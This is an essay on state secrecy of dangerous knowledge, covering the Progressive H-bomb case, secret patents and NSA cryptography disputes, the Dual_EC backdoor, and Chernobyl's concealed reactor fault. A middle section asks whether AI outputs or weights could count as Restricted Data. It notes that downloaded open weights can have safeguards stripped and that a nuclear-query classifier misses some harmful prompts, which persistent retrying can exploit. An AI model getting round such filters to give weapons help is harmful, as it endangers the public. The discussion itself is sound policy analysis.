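The 1954 Act loosened the rules because President Eisenhower wanted American companies and friendly countries to build reactors. The 1946 Act had allowed declassification only if publication would not harm national security at all. The new Act allowed it if publication posed no "undue risk", which let officials weigh a small danger against the benefits. The Act also required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, to keep reviewing what it could release. In 1955 the Commission began giving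 companies permits to see data on civilian uses.

### How researchers learned to be careful

The law's vagueness gave people reasons to hold back even when nobody prosecuted them. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and they complied. *Scientific secrets?* describes physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who tried, soon after Hiroshima, to work out from unclassified material how the bomb functioned, and strayed into classified territory.

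When Truman decided in 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb, the government ordered scientists inside the weapons programme not to discuss technical matters in public, which also limited what they could say about policy. Wellerstein found that the boundary between technical and non-technical was hard to define. Scientists could tell the public that the weapon was immoral, but not that building it would slow the production of atomic bombs while the American stockpile was still small, which was an important argument against it.

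This kind of scope creep can last for decades. In 2015 officials told the physicist Kenneth Ford to cut about 10 percent of his book on the hydrogen bomb, after he volunteered it for review. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Attempt To Censor Parts of a New Book*, one of the proposed cuts was the size of the first test device. Ford pointed out that public photographs showed the device next to men and jeeps, and he kept the disputed material. Someone with less standing or less money for lawyers might have given in, or not submitted the book.

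Some of the strongest criticism of secrecy came from inside the defence establishment. A 1970 Defense Science Board task force, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz, guessed that tight secrecy lasts about five years on average. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* quotes its estimate that the government could profitably cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90 percent. The task force thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but did not consider this practical at the time.

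The secret of the hydrogen bomb was kept from American citizens much longer than from rival governments, so a single average for how long secrets last can mislead. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the first workable design in 1951. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1967, but the American public did not get an accurate outline of how one worked until 1979.

### The Progressive case

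Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, set out to end that secrecy. He had read a 1976 book in which Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that one central idea in the hydrogen bomb was still secret. *The Holocaust Bomb* (Morland, 1999) describes how he compared encyclopedia articles, two of them by Teller and Bethe, and noticed where their diagrams and captions disagreed. He also talked to former laboratory employees and to physicists without access to classified information. Morland wanted to show that there was no real secret to protect and that the mystery discouraged citizens from questioning nuclear policy.

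On 27 February 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, sent his draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication. Government orders that stop speech before publication are called prior restraints, and US courts presume them unconstitutional.

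The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that the danger came from setting out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Warren (1979) agreed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He found that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used, and that it had taken skill to ask the right questions and discard the wrong answers. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

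Combining public facts can produce something new and dangerous. But the person who combined them here had no extensive scientific training, so a government that already had nuclear physicists and atomic bombs could presumably have done it too, and only such a government could have used the result.

Warren accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in the basement, but he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Wrongly stopping the article, he thought, would do damage to press freedom that a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He called this the disparity of risk. On 26 March, after offering the two sides mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction banning publication of the restricted passages until the case was decided.

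The expected harm from publishing is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that publication causes it, and this argument addresses only the size. Warren discussed the size at length, but he found only that the article could shorten some country's path to a bomb. He did not say by how much, or how likely that country was to use one. If a large enough disaster makes the probability irrelevant, a judge could use the same reasoning to suppress almost anything about hydrogen bombs.

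Warren also distinguished this case from that of the Pentagon Papers, the leaked history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers print in 1971. Those documents were historical, and no statute specifically authorised the government to block their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did so here.

### A trial the defendants could not follow

Much of the argument then took place in secret. The government gave the court a detailed and more accurate account of how the bomb worked, so anyone who wanted to answer it needed a clearance. Officials issued 45 clearances to defence lawyers, their staff and expert witnesses, and 23 to court personnel. Morland and the two editors refused clearances because they thought accepting one would amount to a permanent gag order, so they did not know what either side was saying in secret about their article.

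The experts disagreed. Bethe told the court he did not believe the article's design concepts were known outside government weapons programmes. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, said no American weapon he knew of worked the way Morland described. Kidder later wrote privately to Bethe and believed he had persuaded him that the central idea had effectively been public since the mid-1970s. In June, Warren heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in another closed hearing (Warren, in *Memorandum and Order*).

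By then the government was losing control of the information. It had accidentally released classified material, and other people were reconstructing the design themselves. Chuck Hansen, a Californian who followed the case, set out his own version in a letter to a senator. The government declared the letter classified, but a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it in September. The government dropped the case, saying there was no longer anything to protect. Wellerstein thinks it also feared losing. *The Progressive* published the article unaltered in November.

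The lawsuit made the article more accurate. After the case ended, Morland learned from the defence's own appeal brief that he had got part of the mechanism wrong, and he printed a correction in December. The affidavits that passed the censors also confirmed which concepts the government considered essential, which an outsider working from encyclopedias could not otherwise have known.

### What followed

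The predicted spread of hydrogen bombs did not happen. Wellerstein writes that no more countries developed one during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, long after the design had appeared in ordinary reference books. This suggests that materials, factories and experienced engineers were much harder to get than the idea. It doesn't prove that the article helped nobody, since few countries had the atomic bombs they would have needed first.

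The article did not achieve what Morland wanted either. Reporters at his press conference were bored, and a former arms control official judged that the article had not increased public scrutiny or pressure for disarmament. The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions would suffer, but later changed his mind, thinking that exposing the secret had removed some of the glamour that drew good scientists into weapons work.

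Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional. Quist calls the case the only time the government has gone to court to stop a private party who refused to comply. The doctrine has become narrower in practice. Under 1998 regulations, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision came in 2001 and concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

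### Can an AI model be Restricted Data?

A language model combines public information much faster than Morland did. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Atomic Energy Act could already apply to the results. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, they think there is a high chance that a court would treat the answer as Restricted Data, even if every fact in it came from public sources. (Applying the Act's approach to AI research in general is a separate proposal.)

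Their argument about a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, depends on whether the developer can control access to them. If a company keeps the weights to itself and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are born secret. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can remove the safeguards and retrieve the information. The weights, or the part that holds the nuclear knowledge, might then be Restricted Data from the moment training stored that knowledge.

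The Act also requires that the person communicating the data have reason to believe it will injure the country or help a foreign one. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren more or less inferred this from the article's danger. AI companies have gone further than *The Progressive* did by publicly warning that their models might help people make nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could quote those warnings, which would be unfortunate if it led companies to stop issuing them.

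A court might not go this far. Warren's ruling was preliminary, it does not bind other courts, and no appeals court ruled on it. It is also unclear how the 1998 rule would work for a chatbot, since an energy secretary cannot personally review millions of answers. But even if a company never loses in court, its staff may create information they have no right to possess when they test a model by asking for weapon designs, and without clearance they cannot find out whether the answers are correct.

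Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and give every developer a way to get its models tested. Large laboratories can talk to officials privately, but smaller ones may not know whom to ask. Zhang and Henderson also warn that the federal Act might override state laws on the same risk. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable for some of that risk.

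They end up doubting that restricting information is the right tool at all. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to do the same, governments should put more effort into controlling the later steps between a design and a weapon. Morland and his editors argued similarly in 1979 that arms control had to rest on controlling nuclear materials.

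Filtering answers is a more limited approach that has been tried. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The agency listed signs that separate questions about making weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could use it without learning the secrets behind it. In tests on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic put its overall accuracy at about 96 percent.

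So it missed about one harmful prompt in 20, and a persistent user can ask more than once. It raised no false alarms in the test, but a few hundred prompts cannot rule out an error rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones, including discussions of news from the Middle East. The classifier also works only where the company runs the model, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

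## Cryptography and secret patents, 1940s to 2013

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, like the Atomic Energy Act, lets the US government make a private person's idea secret. It applies to anything for which someone seeks a patent. Normally, an inventor publishes how an invention works in exchange for a temporary monopoly on it. A secrecy order prevents both the publication and the monopoly.

### How a secrecy order works

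Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a secrecy order can originate in two ways. If the government has a property interest in an invention, perhaps because it paid for the research, the head of the agency concerned decides whether publication might harm national security. Otherwise, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defence agencies any applications that look sensitive, and must issue an order if any of them demands one. Under an order, the inventor may not disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad without permission. Anyone who does so can lose the patent and any claim against the government, and risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

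An order lasts one year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask the agency for compensation.

These protections have been weak in practice. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and the department had denied 10 and settled eight. The annual renewals had not been happening either, because the Act suspends them during a national emergency and the one President Truman declared in 1950 lasted, for this purpose, until March 1979.

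A secrecy order, unlike ordinary classification, can bind an inventor who has never had any connection to the government. Officials call these inventors "John Does". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), orders against them may be especially open to challenge as prior restraints, but nobody seems to have brought a case.

Secrecy orders can also outlast their purpose. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft, and its patent application came under a secrecy order in 1963. The tiles were also classified, so by 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of scrap that it couldn't throw away. Melting the scrap would have left metal on the furnace walls, which would have made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

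The government had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 applied to a private inventor, though 25 of the previous year's did. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that agencies had not released their current criteria, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether more sensitive inventions or more cautious reviewers caused a jump like this.

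### What secrecy orders did to later invention

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies secrecy orders during the Second World War, when they were used most heavily. The patent office issued about 11,200, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Reviewers from four agencies examined the applications that patent staff thought relevant to defence. One reviewer could impose secrecy, but the office would lift it only if all four agencies agreed. An account from 1945 describes a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

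Gross found records of 8,475 secret applications, excluding those from the atomic bomb project, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He compared these patents with 13,131 that the reviewers had examined but left public, and with other patents of the same type and year. The reviewers picked out the more important inventions, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents.

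Gross compared secret patents filed in different years. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders at once, on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. Among inventors who did not work for the government's wartime research office, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than one filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same difference among public patents. Patents that reviewers had examined and left public showed no such pattern, so the review itself was not the cause. The pattern was also absent among the research office's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of improvements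 but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

Companies also changed what they worked on. The larger the share of a firm's applications in a field that became secret, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting there. The effect was strongest among small firms and firms without a government customer, and it lasted until at least 1960. Gross cannot rule out that some firms kept inventing without filing patents. At the chemical company Du Pont, about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did.

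The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross tracked the new words that wartime patents introduced and found that words from secret patents became relatively more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This is good evidence that the public did not learn the secrets. It is little help in judging whether foreign governments learned them, since what Klaus Fuchs told the Soviet Union did not appear in books either.

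A newer study found a larger effect in peacetime. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they studied the earlier patents that the secret inventions had built on. They matched 1,313 of these earlier patents with 3,176 similar ones that had received the same number of citations up to the year of the order. While the orders were in force, the patents that secret inventions had built on led to about 40 percent fewer follow-on inventions than the matched patents did, and the gap remained after the orders ended.

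Part of that gap could come from defence companies whose later patents were also secret, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar decline among other firms. Their sample contains only orders that the government eventually lifted, so they couldn't measure the effect of those still in force.

### The NSA meets public cryptography

Cryptography was among the fields where wartime reviewers most often imposed secrecy. For decades afterwards the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from outside government. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In their scheme each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private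 key, which decrypts it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA, a practical version that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

In a declassified internal history, the NSA admits that it "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". One idea was to use the rules on arms exports, which covered cryptographic equipment. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who favoured this idea, acted on his own initiative in July 1977. He wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography, and warned that the presentations might break the export law. He gave only his home address, but a journalist soon found out that he worked for the NSA.

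The symposium went ahead. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. Whether he had acted alone hardly mattered to the researchers, because they couldn't tell a private opinion from a threat of prosecution.

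In April 1978 the National Security Agency used the Invention Secrecy Act to keep two inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. The letter gave no reason, end date or instructions for appealing. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received an order on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

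The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it even though the material was already in print, and nobody inside the agency had a way to challenge them. Inman set up a higher committee to review such requests. He also thought the complaints about academic freedom were unfair, since Davida could have published the work in a journal without risking an order. That is true, but it means the law restricted only inventors who told the government about their work.

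Inman made the decision on Nicolai himself. A reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an internal NSA article about it. Two of the agency's directorates opposed a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that so many similar systems were already public that "it is too late to try to close the door". A third directorate disagreed, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". Obama's later order on classification told officials not to classify information when in serious doubt. The NSA article had been marked Top Secret, and the agency took from 2009 to 2021 to answer the request for it.

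### Inman's case for control

Inman made a serious argument in January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director: the agency could not do its job unless it sometimes broke foreign codes. Wallerstein describes three fears: that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, that they would notice weaknesses in the codes they had, and that research would expose weaknesses in American codes. Weaknesses in American codes were hard to fix quickly because the United States was still using some equipment designed soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

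Some of Inman's staff wanted him to keep quiet because they worried that any public discussion might prompt other countries, especially poorer ones, to buy better equipment. In Bostrom's terms, this was an attention hazard. Others in the agency had long argued that protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. Banks and computer networks were starting to need encryption, so withholding good methods could leave them open to fraud or sabotage.

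Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict cryptographic information for up to five years. Violators could be sentenced to up to five years in prison. The NSA history calls the draft "basically dead on arrival".

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his grant proposal because the NSA wanted to pay for that work. He said he would not take the NSA's money because he feared the agency might classify his results. The foundation approved his grant that December, but the terms required him to submit potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for an answer. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change.

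### The voluntary review

Inman then tried persuasion. With money from the National Science Foundation, the American Council on Education set up a group of nine that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory prepublication review, partly because its members lacked clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed letting authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part or comply. Hellman voted for the plan, but Davida voted against it, arguing that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

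By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, and a voluntary system could not prevent that.

The review faded later in the 1980s, probably because the conditions that had made it workable disappeared. Wallerstein had counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. Then companies and foreign universities, which had not agreed to the review, took up the subject. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by Ralph Merkle, another pioneer of public-key cryptography, after the NSA objected. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

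### How long the secrets lasted

Intelligence agencies had already made some of the discoveries that the NSA was trying to contain, which makes it possible to measure how long outsiders took to rediscover them. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

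| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, Ellis | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years |
| A method based on factoring (RSA) | 1973, Cocks | 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974, Williamson | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM | 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir | At least 16 years |

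The first three gaps average four years, close to the five that the Defense Science Board had guessed in 1970. Merkle had begun working on the problem as a student in 1974, so the gap for the basic idea was shorter. After 1977 anyone could read about the methods in a library, and GCHQ's secrecy protected only the fact that it had discovered them first.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and examining how the coded versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key. IBM's researchers knew the method by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they built DES to resist it. The NSA asked them to keep their reasons for the design secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this only in 1994.

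Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography because only a few people at IBM and the NSA knew of it, and hardly anyone else was trying to break modern ciphers in the 1970s. Anyone who thought about computer networks, however, would run into the problem that public-key cryptography solves. The tables of numbers in DES had been public since the mid-1970s, but no outsider worked out which attack they protected against until Biham and Shamir had found it themselves.

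But the secrecy did harm. Designers who didn't know about the attack produced ciphers that were vulnerable to it, including versions of FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT introduced in 1987. The odd tables in DES made it stronger, but academics who asked about them got no proper answer, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in them. The critics were right, though, that the key was too short. According to a Senate committee's findings, quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. In 1976 critics thought a machine costing about $9 million could break DES, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke it with one that cost less than $250,000.

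### High walls around narrow areas

While the NSA was negotiating with cryptographers, other officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. In 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, found that universities were a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviets and that broad controls would do more harm than good. The panel recommended a policy usually summed up as "high walls around narrow areas". University research would be unrestricted unless the technology was moving quickly into use, had direct military applications, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and wasn't available to the Soviets from another country.

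The last condition tests how long rediscovery would take, and much of cryptography would have failed it by then. The panel's report included Wallerstein's account of the voluntary review as an appendix. He warned against copying the arrangement elsewhere, because few other fields were so small or had an agency that understood the research so well.

President Reagan largely adopted the panel's approach in September 1985 in a directive, NSDD-189. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify it if national security requires control. This rules out a middle category of "sensitive" work that is neither classified nor unrestricted. However, the directive makes an exception for restrictions in existing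 statutes, so the arms export law that Meyer had cited still applied.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption system he had written, together with its source code. The State Department told him that under that law he needed an arms dealer's licence. Snuffle turned a hash function, a kind of program that the rules let people export freely, into a cipher, whose export they restricted. Bernstein sued, arguing that he could not teach his own work or discuss it at conferences. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

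A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in *Bernstein* in 1999, but its ruling did not cover object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent. The born secret doctrine had gone without a final ruling in much the same way.

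### Clipper and Dual_EC

By the 1990s the government could no longer keep strong encryption from the public, so it tried to preserve its own access to encrypted communications. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys. The chip's cipher was classified, but officials let five outside experts examine it, who found no significant weakness.

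Each Clipper chip sent a block of data that let investigators find the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking that block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. With only 65,536 possible checksums, this usually took less than an hour, and the user then had strong encryption that the government could not read. Blaze did not need to know the chip's secret cipher to find this weakness. The Clinton administration eventually gave up on the chip.

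Dual_EC, a random number generator, did more damage because the government did not admit that the generator might contain a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved it in 2006 with the NSA's support. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The standard fixed two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator derives a secret number r from its internal state. It outputs most of the digits of r × Q and uses r × P to set its next state. Normally nobody can calculate r × P from r × Q. But whoever chose the points could know a number d such that P = d × Q. Since d × (r × Q) = r × P, that person could take a little output, guess the few missing digits, and calculate the next state and everything after it.

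Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST kept the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues against controls that the NSA was reportedly considering for AI research on codes, and says the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards.

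No outsider has ever recovered the number d for the official points, but other people could still exploit the design. In 2012 intruders changed the software in Juniper Networks firewalls, replacing its Q with their own so that anyone who knew the matching number could decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not discover this until 2015. The loss of trust also spread to other NSA designs. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after delegates from several allied countries said they did not trust the agency's motives.

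## Chernobyl: a reactor fault kept from its operators

The operators of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, had even less warning than the companies that used Dual_EC, a design whose weakness outsiders could suspect but not prove. At the end of an electrical test in the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor exploded. Pressing the button had probably raised the reactor's power. Its designers had known for more than two years that this could happen in some conditions, but the operators' instructions contained no warning.

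The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear power and sets safety standards for it. The report is usually called INSAG-7, after the advisory group that wrote it. It revised the group's first report, from 1986, and reprinted two Soviet investigations.

### How a shutdown could raise the power

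Operators slow a reactor's chain reaction by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. Chernobyl had RBMK reactors, in which graphite slowed the neutrons and water carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. The void coefficient, named after the steam bubbles, or voids, measures this effect and is positive when more steam speeds up the reaction.

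A small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor, written β, emerge late, and this delay makes the reactor controllable. Reactivity measures the chain reaction's tendency to grow. If a change adds more than β to it, the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers had calculated that losing all the cooling water would add 2β at first and then shut the reactor down. According to calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987, it would add 5β and cause a runaway reaction.

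The control rods had a separate fault. Each had a length of graphite hanging below its absorber, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When operators pulled a rod all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, and the reaction there sped up. This was dangerous only if many rods started from the very top and the core was producing much of its power near the bottom. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, so the absorbers could not quickly counter the increase.

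Operators tracked the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still in the core. The rules set a minimum of 15 rods. Research after the accident, cited by the Soviet investigators, showed how important the margin was.

| Margin | First effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | A strong fall in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | A fall of less than β in six seconds |
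| 7 rods | A rise during the first eight seconds |

The margin fell to between 6 and 8 rods during the test, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), a translated record of a top-secret meeting of the Soviet leadership. The operators probably did not know the figure, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

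### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, had a serious accident on 30 November 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, describe how an operator disconnected the wrong generator and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to restart it quickly with almost all the control rods out. Part of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material spread over the surrounding region.

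The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name disguised its work on nuclear weapons, ran the Leningrad plant. The Ministry of Energy was to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl, but its staff were not allowed to read the investigation files. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the Leningrad control room the next day but could not read the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with the Energy Ministry. The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had destroyed the channel.

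Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, some written decades later, so the details are uncertain. But the IAEA also reached their main conclusion, that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. By 1976, the investigators of that accident had learned enough to recommend work on a faster shutdown system, but Soviet reactors got one only after 1986.

Chernobyl's operators were given a rule that came from the Leningrad accident, but they were not told the full reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the 1986 test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the limits on the margin entered the regulations after that accident. Below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. The IAEA found that operators thought the minimum was there to help them keep the power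 even across the core. They did not know that a low margin also made the void coefficient more dangerous. A skilled operator who thought the rods were only for balancing the power might well believe he could manage for a while with fewer than the recommended number.

### The 1983 start-up tests

In November and December 1983, engineers measured the rod fault while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. On 2 February 1984, the RBMK's design institute described the results in a letter, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. Its mailing list included the directors of four nuclear plants, among them Viktor Bryukhanov of Chernobyl.

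The information reached the plant's management, but in a reassuring form. The largest rise the engineers had measured was 0.03β, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make the reaction uncontrollable. The letter said the rise had never appeared when all the rods dropped together, because some were always partway in. It called the effect "a known phenomenon", proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods, and suggested studying changes to the rods.

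The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the reactor's scientific supervisor, was more worried. INSAG-7 quotes the institute's warning that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". The designers did not change the rods, and the plants did not adopt the proposed limit. The limit might not have been enough, since the Soviet investigators calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

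### What was secret and what nobody passed on

The Leningrad files were kept secret from the people who needed them. The KGB also had reports on the RBMK's weaknesses, including its lack of a protective containment structure, according to UNITED24 Media's *Chornobyl’s Secret Files Show the Disaster Was Even Worse Than We Thought*. The 1984 letter, however, shows no classification marking in translation, although it hid the names of institutes behind post-box numbers, a common Soviet practice. It also recommended adding guidance to the operating instructions, so secrecy does not seem to have stopped Bryukhanov from warning his operators.

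Ordinary bad management explains much of the failure to tell operators about the fault. According to the Politburo record, the government had ordered training centres for RBMK operators in 1980, but six years later there were none. The designers also could not have told operators everything, because they had not worked it out themselves. The Soviet investigators found no calculations of the void coefficient for power levels below 50 percent of the maximum, and the test began at about 6 percent.

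### How much secrecy explains

In a reply to the IAEA's experts, also in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov argued that if a reactor can explode in conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its operation, not to inform operators better. "What need is there for explanation?" he asked. His example was cooling water close to its boiling point, which he said was unavoidable in an RBMK. The principle is sound, although he had an obvious interest in blaming the designers. His argument is weaker when applied to the control rods, because operators could have kept enough of them partly inserted if they had known why it mattered.

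The designers knew about the rods and had several ways to fix them. Within a month and a half of the explosion, they announced measures that included adjusting a switch so that full-length rods always stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who led one of the investigations in INSAG-7, blamed their earlier inaction on money. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Its factories could easily make parts for the RBMK but could not mass-produce the pressure vessels that a rival design needed.

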